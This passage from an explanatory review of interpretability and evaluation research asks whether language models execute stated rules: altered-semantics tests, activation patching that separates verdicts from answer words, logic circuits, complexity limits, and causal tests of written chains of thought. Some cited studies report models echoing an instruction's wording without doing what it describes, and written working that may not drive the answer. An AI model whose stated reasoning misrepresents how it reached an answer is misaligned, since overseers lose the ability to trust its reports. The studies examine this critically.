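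All five models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. But an answer that copied suitable fragments of the prompt could also beat random strings. A harder task rules this out by using numbers and punctuation, so the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. On this task, where a score of 1 means a perfect match, Qwen in thinking mode typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0.

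Qwen also produced some perfect translations, which are hard to explain by character co-occurrence. Zimmerman and colleagues wanted only to show that such rule-following exists, and a few good cases are enough to show that. The results are much less reassuring for anyone who needs a model to follow an unfamiliar rule every time.

### Instructions to reason in the wrong way

A model may also ignore an instruction because following it would lead to a worse answer. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) told models which kind of reasoning to use. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction infers a general rule from cases, and abduction infers the best explanation of an observation. The questions included logic problems, number sequences, stories with a missing middle, and factual claims to check against evidence. Each question suited one kind of reasoning,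 but the instruction sometimes specified another.

A language model, usually GPT-5.1, then classified the reasoning in each answer. Its labels agreed well with those of human judges. In 43.5 percent of all answers, models used the suitable kind of reasoning despite an instruction to use another, and in 18.6 percent they followed an instruction to use an unsuitable kind. When the two conflicted, models therefore used suitable reasoning more than twice as often as they followed the instruction. On the logic problems, answers with suitable reasoning were 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those that complied with an unsuitable instruction.

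The prompt asks the model both to answer correctly and to reason in a certain way, and the experiment measures which demand the model follows. So the result isn't good evidence that models can't follow rules. A mathematician asked to continue a number sequence by deduction, but given no general rule to deduce from, would probably ignore the request too.

A tester could also easily mistake the wording of an answer for compliance. Llama 3.3 70B was told to use abduction to decide whether the city of Missoula is in Montana, although one of the premises already included this fact. It wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then took the answer directly from the premise, which is deduction. Tan and colleagues found that models often borrowed such phrases from the instruction without doing what the phrases describe.

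Switching on the Qwen models' thinking mode made them more likely to choose suitable reasoning but less likely to comply. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) also found that longer reasoning and reasoning-focused training often made models worse at obeying users' constraints on mathematics problems. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that reasoning models follow instructions less well in their working than in their final answers, perhaps because developers train them on answers that a program can check and pay little attention to the working.

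This need not contradict the results on programs, where the reasoning models handled altered rules best. A model can only get the right value for a program by using the altered rules, but it can solve a mathematics problem correctly and still break a constraint on how to write the solution. Training on checked answers would therefore reward rule-following on the programs but not on the mathematics problems.

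### A formula for judging harm

Rules can conflict with moral habits as well. Chen, in *Entropy Jurisprudence*, a workshop paper from 2026, gave six models a formula for judging how harmful an action was:

$$E = H \times R$$

A model that uses the formula should change its judgment when the values of H and R require it. In 720 trials on four borderline cases, Qwen3 applied the formula reliably, sometimes reaching a harmful conclusion as a result. Gemma 3 ignored the values and answered "guilty" 97.5 percent of the time. Llama 3 invented values far outside the permitted scale to fit the verdict it favoured. Yet all the models scored 50 percent on a measure based only on the final verdicts.

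The study is small. If Chen divided the trials evenly, each model answered each case only 30 times. Results were more mixed in another 2,400 trials. When the correct value of R was in the middle of the scale, Qwen3 gave the expected value 20.3 percent of the time, while Gemma 3 did so 71.2 percent of the time. Rewording the prompt changed the rate at which models carried out the rule by up to 72.5 percentage points. Llama 3 carried it out 82.5 percent of the time when the prompt asked for numbered steps, but only 22.5 percent of the time when it asked for a chain of thought. Results from a single prompt are therefore not enough to call one model faithful to rules and another not.

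### Two ways to misread the results

A model that gives the habitual answer may have worked out what the rule requires and failed to act on it, just as someone who has just moved from France to Britain may look the wrong way before crossing the road despite knowing that cars there drive on the left. The results for QwQ 32B make this plausible. Among programs with swapped meanings, it solved only 7 percent in one notation but 71 percent in the other. The swaps were the same, so the low score can't mean that the model is generally unable to use a swapped rule.

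Even a low error rate per step can also cause frequent failures on long tasks. The computer-generated programs typically take about 190 steps to run. If a model got each step right with a probability of 0.995, and any error spoiled the result, it would finish only $0.995^{190}$, or about 39 percent, of these programs correctly.

Slips of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because they should also occur with the usual meanings, and QwQ scored 98 percent on those. The wrong answers could help separate the causes. In the counting program above, a model that falls back on habit will answer 5, while one that loses its place might answer 2 or 3, but an accuracy score counts all of these as the same mistake. A long run of 5s would show that habit was responsible and not slips, though it wouldn't prove that the model hadn't registered the rule, since a strong habit could interfere every time.

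Success in a conflict case does not prove that a model used the rule. PLSemanticsBench mostly exchanged symbols for their opposites, such as plus for minus and "less than" for "greater than". A model might notice one or two of these changes and then reverse everything, without reading the other rules. The same shortcut works for a dog/cat rule with the words swapped, because there are only two possible answers. It fails if plus means minus, minus means times and times means plus. The tense endings in the invented language follow this three-way pattern, so a correct translation there is better evidence than a correct answer after a simple swap.

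In other tasks, any shortcut is harder to guess. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, measured which combinations of phrases in a legal case influenced a model's judgment. Even when the judgment looked correct, many of these combinations reflected misleading or irrelevant considerations. Relevant considerations may have outweighed them in those cases, but might not in others.

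A tester can design a conflict case only for a shortcut she has thought of. For large commercial models, she also has to guess which habits training created, since outsiders can't usually inspect the training text.

### An experiment with a controlled corpus

Researchers could avoid much of this guesswork by generating their own text and training small models on it from scratch. They would then know every rule, number and answer the models had seen.

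The text could consist of prompts like the dog/cat one, with thresholds and numbers from 0 to 99 and various output words. The models might train on one million of the 99 million versions counted earlier. The researchers should first set the parameters of one network by hand so that it solves every prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did. This would rule out the size of the network as the explanation if the trained models then failed.

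They would also have to look for statistical features that predict the right word. For example, high numbers exceed most thresholds, so a model that printed the first word for any number from 50 up, and the second word for any lower number, would be right 75 percent of the time without using the threshold. The test prompts should therefore include many where this shortcut fails, such as a threshold of 95 with the number 90.

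Next, the researchers would create a habit by having 95 percent of the training rules that contain both "dog" and "cat" assign "dog" to numbers above the threshold. Rules with "lamp" and "fork" would assign each word to those numbers equally often. Finally, the researchers would withhold some combinations of threshold and number from training, such as any threshold in the forties with a number within ten of it, whatever the words. These combinations would appear only in the test, in lamp/fork rules, ordinary dog/cat rules and reversed dog/cat rules.

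The lamp/fork rules test whether a model can handle new combinations when habit is no help. The reversed dog/cat rules test whether it can still do so when habit gets in the way. Before training, the researchers would publish what they take each result to mean:

| New lamp/fork prompts | New reversed dog/cat prompts | View favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50 or 75 percent correct | Mostly the habitual word | Models only reproduce regularities, in the narrow sense of familiar words and surface features |
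| Near 100 percent correct | Clearly worse, and worse still when the habit is stronger | Pattern matching can be inference: the model responds to the condition but remains sensitive to content |
| Near 100 percent correct | Near 100 percent correct, however strong the habit | The model learned a general procedure, so the narrow claim about regularities is false for it |

They should also decide in advance what counts as "near" and "clearly worse", and train perhaps ten copies of each model, because copies that start from different random parameters may learn different things. They would repeat the training with "dog" above the threshold in 60, 80 and 99 percent of the dog/cat rules to vary the strength of the habit.

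None of the results in the table support the view that the right causal structure is enough for inference, because scores alone don't reveal that structure. Researchers would have to look inside the models that passed to check for it. No score would persuade someone who thinks that inference requires responsibility or a place in a social practice.

A failure in small models wouldn't show that large models fail too, since large models learn from much more varied text. The researchers could test the effect of variety by keeping the number of training prompts at one million and changing how many different rules they contain. With only a hundred rules, a model could store most of the answers. If models succeeded on the withheld combinations only above a certain number of rules, developers would have a rough idea of how varied the training text has to be before a model stops relying on stored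 answers.

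## Does the model compute the condition internally?

A model told to print "dog" for numbers greater than 5 and "cat" for all others may compute internally whether the number is greater than 5. Test scores can't show whether it does, and ordinary patching experiments often can't either, because the number, the truth of the condition and the answer word usually change together. Suppose researchers copy an internal state from a run on 3 into a run on 7, and the output changes from "dog" to "cat". The copied state may contain the digit 3, the result that the condition is false, or just the word "cat". To find out which, researchers need prompts in which these three don't always change together.

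### Four prompts

Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the verdict from the word. They varied the number and the rule independently, which gives four prompts (shown here with 7 and 3 as the numbers):

| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition true? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | greater than 5: dog, otherwise cat | 7 | yes | dog |
| New number | greater than 5: dog, otherwise cat | 3 | no | cat |
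| Swapped words | greater than 5: cat, otherwise dog | 7 | yes | cat |
| Both changed | greater than 5: cat, otherwise dog | 3 | no | dog |

Researchers ran a model on the original prompt and used activation patching to replace its state at a single layer with the state from another prompt. They patched only the last token, just before the answer, so later layers could still use the original rule.

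The "both changed" prompt is especially useful for testing whether the copied state contains the answer word or the verdict on the condition. Its number fails the condition, but its right answer is "dog", as in the original. If the copied state contains the word, the output stays "dog". If it contains the verdict "no", later layers apply the original rule, which assigns "cat" to "no", and the output becomes "cat". With the "swapped words" prompt, a copied word changes the output to "cat" and a copied verdict leaves it at "dog". The "new number" prompt changes the output to "cat" in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

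### From verdict to word

In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, the verdict appeared first and the word replaced it one layer later. The table shows how often a copied state changed the answer in the English version:

| Layer | State from "both changed" | State from "swapped words" | What the state seems to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | 97–100% | 0% | the verdict |
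| 23 | 0% | 99% | the word |

At layers 20 to 22, the state from the "both changed" prompt led to "dog" in its own prompt and to "cat" in the original one. A state that only stored a word could not do this. The result is also hard to explain if the model merely continues with whichever word is familiar after such an instruction, because we would then have no reason to expect a state that works with either assignment of the words.

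Thavarasa and Sukumar also copied states at the position of the number itself. This had the largest effect at layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20. The model apparently processes the number where it appears and then moves information to the end of the prompt.

They repeated the main experiment on Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and with prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, keeping the answer words in English. They set a criterion before running these 18 combinations. At the layer where the "new number" state changed the answer most often, the "both changed" state had to change it at least 60 percent of the time and the "swapped words" state at most 20 percent.

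Seventeen of the 18 combinations met the criterion. In all 18, the "new number" state changed the answer 96 to 100 percent of the time, and the "swapped words" state changed it at most 2 percent of the time. The combination that failed was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the "both changed" state changed the answer 57 percent of the time. It met the criterion at another layer, and Thavarasa and Sukumar take this as a sign that their method of choosing layers was at fault. They may be right, but they picked that layer after seeing the results, so this result is weaker evidence than the other 17.

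Damage to the model doesn't explain the changes. The researchers counted a change only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30 percent of the probability, and states from unrelated prompts changed the answer only about 4 percent of the time. The study included only cases in which the model answered all four prompts correctly, so the results show what happens when these models comply but provide little evidence about why they sometimes don't.

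### Other words and other conditions

Further tests on Gemma-3-4B gave the same pattern with "block" and "allow", with "flag" and "approve", and with longer answers such as "snow leopard". The pattern also held for a rule with three ranges of numbers and three answer words, where Thavarasa and Sukumar rotated the words among the ranges instead of swapping them. States from a different range changed the answer at least 98 percent of the time, and states that differed only in the assignment of words never did.

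The evidence for other conditions is weaker. The researchers tested thresholds of 3 and 7, membership in the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and whether a letter is a vowel. For each condition, copying the state at some middle or late layer changed the answer 100 percent of the time. But they changed only the number or letter in the prompts, so the copied state could have contained the answer word. For the thresholds of 3 and 7, they selected layers 27 and 29, which come after the layer where the word had replaced the verdict in the main experiment. Earlier layers also had strong effects, so the model may well use the same mechanism for all these conditions, but only the four-prompt design could show that it does.

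The numbers appear to be single digits, so a model could also set the state to "yes" or "no" by looking up which digit is larger in a small stored table. People probably do this too, since few adults need to count to compare 7 with 5. Unlike the lookup table discussed at the beginning, this one supplies only the comparison, so the model can still have a single state that controls the answers for many numbers, as Evans and Davies required. But we couldn't infer from its success with single digits how it compares 4,312 with 4,321.

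### A direction that works for one pair of words

After reaching a verdict, a model still has to choose the word that the rule assigns to that verdict. Thavarasa and Sukumar call this step routing, and they looked for a part of the network that does it for any pair of words.

The researchers trained a linear map to find one to eight directions in the model's state at the layer where the answer word first appears. Copying the state along these directions from a "swapped words" prompt was supposed to exchange "dog" and "cat", and it did so for all 32 new items in all three models, even with only one direction. The directions therefore scored perfectly as a router on the usual measure, interchange-intervention accuracy.

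As a transfer control, they then froze the directions and tried them on prompts with "fox" and "owl". If the directions acted on a part of the network that assigns whatever words the rule names, they should have exchanged these words too. They did so at most 1.3 percent of the time in Gemma-3-4B and essentially never in the other two models.

A direction with no connection to the rule can pass the original test by making "cat" more probable and "dog" less probable, which changes the answer. The test couldn't detect this because its new items had different numbers but the same two words. Earlier, Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on untrained networks using flexible maps. Here the map was linear and used a single direction, but the score on the trained pair would still have misled the researchers in all three models.

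Two further results support this explanation. In Gemma-3-4B, the directions found with English prompts swapped "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts at least 97 percent of the time, so they depend on the answer words and not on the language of the rule. The researchers also trained a map on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together, since a map trained on a single pair might succeed without finding a general router. The new directions worked perfectly for both pairs but less than 1 percent of the time for "fox/owl". They worked up to 46 percent of the time for "flag/approve", probably because these words resemble "block" and "allow".

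The directions don't represent the same thing in every model. In the two Gemma models, they partly match the difference between a state that leads to "dog" and one that leads to "cat". They hardly match it in Qwen3-8B, so the explanation that they just make the word more likely is less complete for that model.

Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that the test is modular but that routing, under the methods they tried, is not. The qualification matters because the models must be choosing words somehow. They answered correctly when the words were swapped, and the same verdict led to different words under different rules. Later layers may use the verdict to find the right word in the prompt and copy it. If so, the last token would carry the verdict and then the word, with no general "routing state" to find. The researchers searched for linear directions there, and for attention heads that handle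 the routing. The heads that mattered when the number changed were nearly the same as those that mattered when the words were swapped, which is also what we would expect if the same heads fetch the right word in both cases.

The difference between the two steps matters to developers. A tool that reads the verdict inside a model might warn them that the model has classified a request as medical before it replies. If a tool instead pushes the model from "answer" towards "refuse", it might stop working when someone changes the wording to "decline".

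### The stated rule or the examples

Every prompt in these experiments contained eight worked examples, such as "Number: 6 Output: dog". The model could have learned from them that large numbers go with "dog" and ignored the sentence stating the rule. With single digits, eight examples can cover most of the possible numbers.

If so, they still formed an internal verdict about the number, but they didn't deduce the answer from the rule.

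Thavarasa and Sukumar don't say whether they also changed the answers in the examples when they swapped the words in the rule. If they did, the models could have found the right answer from the examples alone. If they didn't, the examples contradicted the rule, and correct answers would be strong evidence that the models used the rule instead.

The study has other limits. It is a preprint from August 2026, with one run for each combination of model and language. The largest model tested has about 12 billion parameters, and outsiders can't patch the internal states of the leading commercial models to see whether they work the same way. The task is also very simple, whereas real instructions often contain several rules, and a model must first find the one that applies.

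### Finding the rule that applies

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied this step in *A Implies B*. A typical prompt contains two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. After four or six worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that gives the truth value of either C or E. For C, the proof should begin with A, the fact that makes the rule apply.

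The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes both the relevant rule and the first letter of the proof. They then copied the states of individual attention heads between the two versions to see which heads affected that letter. In Gemma-2-9B they found four groups of heads, which work roughly in this order:

- Some find the rule whose conclusion matches the question.
- Some move this information to the end of the prompt.
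- Some look up the relevant facts.
- Some select the letter that begins the proof.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether 13 of these heads were enough by letting them process the original question while fixing every other head to its state for the altered question. The model kept 94 percent of its preference for the right letter. Without the heads that look up facts, that figure fell to 17 percent. Removing any of the other groups made the model prefer the letter that answers the altered question.

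They also swapped the positions of the two rules and changed nothing else. The answer stays the same, but a head that locates a rule has to attend to a different position. As expected, the swap affected the heads that locate the rule, while changing which facts were true mainly affected the heads that retrieve facts. So the evidence for these roles doesn't come only from where the heads attend.

This is closer to a derivation than the dog/cat experiment is, because the model has to combine a rule with a separate fact. It is also some evidence that models look up words and facts in the prompt, as the proposed explanation of routing requires. However, Hong and colleagues examined only the first letter of the proof. The model still had to state the rule and the truth value of C, and it might do that in some other way.

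Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B could also have used a shortcut, because the researchers used only rules with "or" for these models, which wrote correct proofs 83 and 70 percent of the time, respectively. If A is true and B is false, a model can begin a proof from "A or B implies C" correctly by naming whichever of the two is true, without reading the word "or". This would fail for "A and B implies C", where the proof should begin with B because B's falsity prevents the conclusion. The larger Gemma-2-27B handled both kinds of rule with 86 percent accuracy. It had additional heads that attended to "and" and "or", and patching them strongly affected the answer. It therefore provides the best evidence of sensitivity to the logical word, although the researchers analyzed it less completely.

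All three models did most of this work only after reading the question. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found an earlier effect in GPT-2. The paper used sentences of the form "if x, then z" and replaced the internal states for z with those for a different consequence. Replacing them at the first layer changed the answer to match the new consequence about half the time. By layer 6, it did so only about 5 percent of the time. GPT-2 may already have moved the information elsewhere by then, or it may never have used it much. The result gives little support to the paper's expectation that the model would collect information in early layers and apply rules in later ones.

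### Stages in evaluating an expression

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar sequence of steps across a wider range of logic problems. Its dataset, PropLogic-MI, covers eleven rules of propositional logic. In one problem, A is true, B is false, and the model must say whether "not A or not B" is true. Harder problems add an intermediate variable, so the model has to evaluate one expression before another.

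The eleven rules are all identities, such as the equivalence of "not (not A)" and A, and none is an "if-then" rule. The model's task is to calculate a truth value, so the study is relevant to how models test a complex condition, but not to how they act on the result.

The researchers replaced the states for one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer, in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing the facts this way did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the question in late layers. The pattern stayed the same when they put the facts after the expression, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

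They also changed one fact so that the right answer reversed, then copied internal states from the original prompt to restore the old answer. In the middle layers, influence moved from the positions of the facts in the prompt to the positions of the variables in the expression. We would expect this if the model were filling in the variables' values. On harder problems, the positions of the facts kept more influence in late layers, perhaps because the model was still using the facts.

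The results for Llama and Mistral need more caution than those for Qwen. The researchers analyzed only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly both before and after the change. The two answers are usually opposites, so random guessing would get about 25 percent of pairs right. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got 75 percent right. Llama got 38 percent and Mistral 35 percent, so many of the pairs they got right could be due to chance.

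Qwen3-14B's accuracy also varied by problem type. When the facts came first, it was right on every problem based on De Morgan's laws, which relate "not", "and" and "or", but on only 54 percent of those based on "A and not A", which is always false. A general procedure for evaluating expressions should be at least as accurate on the second kind. The model may follow a sequence of stages without carrying out each stage in the same way for every problem.

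### Shortcuts inside a working mechanism

A mechanism can respond to the premises and still depend on a shortcut. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found something like this for syllogisms, mainly in GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters). They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probability of C, the right answer, with that of B.

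To find the states that connect the premises "All A are B" and "All B are C", the researchers replaced the B in the second premise with an unrelated letter. The premises then no longer share a term, so the only supported way to complete "All A are" is B, from the first premise. Restoring states from the original prompt revealed four steps. Early on, the model leans towards repeating "All A are B". Some attention heads detect that B appears twice. A head in layer 11 then makes B less probable, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

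Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, and note that a human expert would instead apply a rule of inference. The model reaches C partly by ruling out a word that appears twice. A useful further test would be "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". B again appears twice, but C doesn't follow. A model that relies on the repetition would still favor C. Kim and colleagues tested fifteen forms of syllogism, all of them valid, so their results don't show whether the model would do this.

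The mechanism generalized to some extent. It still worked when numbers replaced the letters, and its heads were necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which GPT-2 Medium reached at least 60 percent accuracy. The researchers also found similar patterns in some other small models. But with real words, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", other heads interfered, and the heads that handled letters were still necessary but no longer sufficient. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned a transferable mechanism, though not one made of abstract logical operations.

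In another case, a model contains both a shortcut and a general procedure. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". The model had to give the value of a variable named in the last line, which can take up to four steps to find. Early in training, it learned to print the number from the first or second line. Its accuracy rose to 56 percent at that stage and exceeded 99.9 percent much later.

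To see how the trained model found the answer, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and patched in the resulting states. The number usually moved from one assignment to the next until it reached the variable in the question. They also identified separate groups of directions for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only these directions had the predicted effect 92 percent of the time for numbers and 87 percent for names. This counts against the 2023 finding, cited by Gottlieb and colleagues, that transformers lack variable binding, at least as a claim about what they can learn.

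The model still used the early shortcut, however. When the answer was on the first line, it moved the number almost directly to the end of the prompt, and it used the longer procedure mainly where the shortcut would have failed. Wu and colleagues knew where to look because they had followed the model through training. Someone who saw only the final score would have no reason to suspect that the model used two methods.

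The strongest evidence that models use a collection of shortcuts comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in several language models and found many that each respond to a simple pattern in the input numbers and make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron might respond when the result falls within some range. Together, these neurons usually produce the right answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a robust algorithm and memorization.

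*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that the small model Gemma-2-2b uses substantially different computations for closely related arithmetic problems. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) raises the same concern about multi-step problems that models solve without writing out their working. It warns that models may succeed on factual questions because certain names often occur together in the training text.

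These findings are compatible with the dog/cat results. A bag of heuristics could determine that 7 is greater than 5 and store the result in a single state that later layers use. On the causal view, this could count as executing the conditional, since the answer causally depends on that result. Someone who also requires a general procedure for comparing numbers would want to know how the model arrives at the result, and whether it remains correct for numbers unlike those in training.

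### A patch that separates the verdict from the number

Thavarasa and Sukumar's four prompts separate the verdict from the word but not from the number, because the number also changed whenever the condition changed from true to false. The states at layers 20 to 22 might therefore contain the digit, or something like "a small number", and later layers might make the comparison.

The researchers give two reasons to doubt this. The number's own position stops affecting the answer by layer 20, and a single direction associated with truth accounts for about two-thirds of the effect. But the first result would also occur if the model had copied the digit to the end of the prompt, and a single direction could also represent a number's size. They acknowledge that patching between prompts with different thresholds would settle the matter and that they haven't done it.

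The experiment could start with the number 6 and a threshold of 5, for which the answer is "dog". The donor prompt would keep the 6 but raise the threshold to 7, so that the condition is false. If copying the donor's state changes the answer to "cat", the digit can't be responsible, because it is the same in both prompts. Further donors would rule out other explanations:

| Donor prompt | Its own answer | Output if the state contains the verdict | Output if it contains the number | Output if it contains the word |
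|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 7, number 6 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| Threshold 7, number 6, words swapped | dog | cat | dog | dog |
| Threshold 3, number 4 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| Vowel rule, letter b, words swapped | dog | cat | unclear | dog |

The vowel rule is included because the state might contain the number and the threshold but not the result of comparing them. In the first three rows, such a state would produce the same outputs as one that contains a verdict. But the letter b and the word "vowel" give later layers no numbers to compare. If the state still changed the answer to "cat", it would have to contain something closer to a plain "no" that applies whatever the condition is about.

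The original prompt and the donor with a threshold of 7 could use the same worked examples. The numbers 0 to 5 go with "cat" and the numbers 8 and 9 go with "dog" under both thresholds, which gives exactly eight examples. The two prompts would then differ in one digit of the rule. If a model answered "dog" to one and "cat" to the other, the difference could not have come from the examples.

The researchers should then repeat the experiment without examples, so that nothing contradicts or supports the swapped rules either. They should keep the requirement that a model answer at least 85 percent of the prompts correctly. If Gemma-3-4B fails, they would need a larger open model, because they would learn little about how models follow the rule by patching one that can't follow it.

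They should also name the layers in advance. For Gemma-3-4B these would be layers 20 to 22, unless a separate set of prompts without examples shows that the change from verdict to word now happens elsewhere. If the outputs matched the verdict column, the model would have computed the condition from the rule in its prompt and used the result to choose the word. If they matched the number column, the layers that seemed to hold a verdict would hold only the information needed to reach it, and researchers would have to look for the comparison in later layers.

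## Does written-out reasoning carry out the inference?

The patching experiments looked for the condition inside a single pass of the network. But many current models write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text becomes input to later passes. If a model writes "7 is greater than 5", that sentence is part of the context when it goes on to write "so the output is dog". An inference too long for one pass could therefore take place over many passes, with the written steps as intermediate results. The model could also select "dog" in its first pass and then write working that has no effect on the answer.

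Højer's point that a model applies the same function at every step also holds when the model writes out its reasoning. But someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also uses the same few skills repeatedly, and she gets a result she couldn't have reached in her head.

### How far a single pass can go

Suppose a prompt gives the fact A and the rules "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then D" and so on, and asks whether some later letter is true. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that each layer carries out one round of forward chaining. With ten such layers, the network derives B in the first layer, C in the second and K in the tenth. It would need an eleventh layer to reach L, and a longer prompt doesn't add layers.

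A network could follow longer chains by combining rules. One layer could turn "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", and combine every other neighbouring pair in the same way. The next layer could combine the results into rules that span four steps, and the layer after that could reach eight. Ten layers could cover chains of up to 1,024 steps, but no longer. This method works less well when rules have several conditions, because the extra conditions can accumulate with each layer. For example, "if A then B" and "if B and X then C" combine into "if A and X then C".

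*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results from complexity theory that make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple gates. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in the class $\mathrm{TC}^0$, if it stores its numbers with realistic precision. This class contains the problems that circuits of "not", "and", "or" and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length and the depth doesn't grow.

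The class P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. One is Horn entailment, the problem of deciding whether a conclusion follows from facts and rules of the form "if A and B and so on, then C". It is P-complete, which means that a simple procedure can translate any problem in P into it. So if one-pass transformers could solve Horn entailment at every input size, $\mathrm{TC}^0$ would contain all of P.

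Written steps remove this limit. After reading the prompt, the model can write "B", find the rule that begins with B on its next pass, write "C", and continue. Each step needs the same short computation, and longer chains take more passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input length. They also found that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which would allow about ten for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Under similar assumptions, a model with so few steps still can't solve Horn entailment in general.

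All this depends on the unproven assumption that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and P are different. Most complexity theorists believe it, but if the two classes were equal, circuits of some fixed depth could solve every Horn problem. The proof about written steps also uses an idealized kind of attention and a slightly modified architecture, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist, which training might not find.

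The limit applies to a network that has to be right on problems of every size, not to any one short rule. Real models accept contexts of limited length, and for any given length, some network is large enough to handle everything that fits. The dog/cat rule needs only a comparison and a choice between two words. Comparing two numbers is well within $\mathrm{TC}^0$, however many digits they have, so a model doesn't need written-out reasoning to execute this conditional.

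The theorems also don't show that the steps have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes models that gain extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly before they write anything. More computation in sequence lifts the limit. A model that writes out its working gets this extra computation, but it may not derive its answer from the written steps.

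### Do the written steps cause the answer?

To find out, researchers change a step and see what happens to the answer. *LIFT* (2025) calls a piece of working faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps, and scores a step $r_i$ by how much the answer loses when someone replaces it:

$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the original working and $r^{(i)}$ the working with step $i$ changed. If the change lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. But the probability could also fall because the change disrupted the model's processing. Predicting which new answer should appear is more informative.

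Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, edited the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The prompts contained facts about made-up names, such as "the tutor of Blim is Torv" and "the guard of Torv is Sneff". Asked for the guard of Blim's tutor, the model should write "Torv", then "Sneff". Suppose the prompt also says "the guard of Mork is Dask". If the researchers change "Torv" to "Mork" in the model's reasoning and let it continue, its answer should become "Dask".

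On problems with two to six steps, the answer changed to the predicted name 88.2 percent of the time. A model that had fixed its answer before it started writing wouldn't do this. General confusion probably doesn't explain it either, because the model had to look up the right facts about the new name. The prompt still contained the premise that Blim's tutor was Torv, so the model followed its written steps where they conflicted with the premises.

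Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then left the text unchanged and patched the model's internal states at the words of the step. This produced the predicted answer 76.9 percent of the time, against about 11 percent when they patched a random position. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model relies on its steps. But patching may have had less effect than editing partly because they patched one layer at a time, which left the original name in the layers below, where it could still affect the processing of later words. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83 percent of the time.

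The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps. Patching gave the predicted answer in 68 percent of cases on two-step problems but only 30 percent on six-step problems, where the steps should be most useful.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used more ordinary questions. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they judged that the model followed the error to a wrong answer. Of the three models, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained specifically for reasoning.

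| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning has little effect on a model's answers to tasks it finds easy, but a real effect on tasks it finds hard. Difficulty matters much more than the kind of error introduced. When they changed a number in Gemma's working, its answer followed the error in 3.9 percent of school maths problems and 64.5 percent of harder arithmetic problems. The rate for puzzles was 40.9 percent, which is probably too high, because two people who checked a sample found that the scoring had counted some right answers as wrong. In their random sample, the rates were 0 percent for school maths, 15 percent for exam questions and 24 percent for puzzles, which is the same order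 as before.

"Decorative" is too strong a word for the written reasoning in the easy cases. The question was still in the context and often contradicted the altered step, so Gemma could have used it to correct the error. Gemma also kept writing after the error, and the new steps may have produced the right answer. Its recovery shows that the altered step didn't determine the answer, but the rest of the working may have.

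Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the cases where the tested model didn't follow the error into silent recovery and open correction. The share classified as silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on how they worded the instructions. This variation matters most for the DeepSeek model. Its low rates of following the error may come from a habit of checking its steps, which Jia and Mu trace to reinforcement learning, and on this test a model that checks its steps looks much like one that ignores them.

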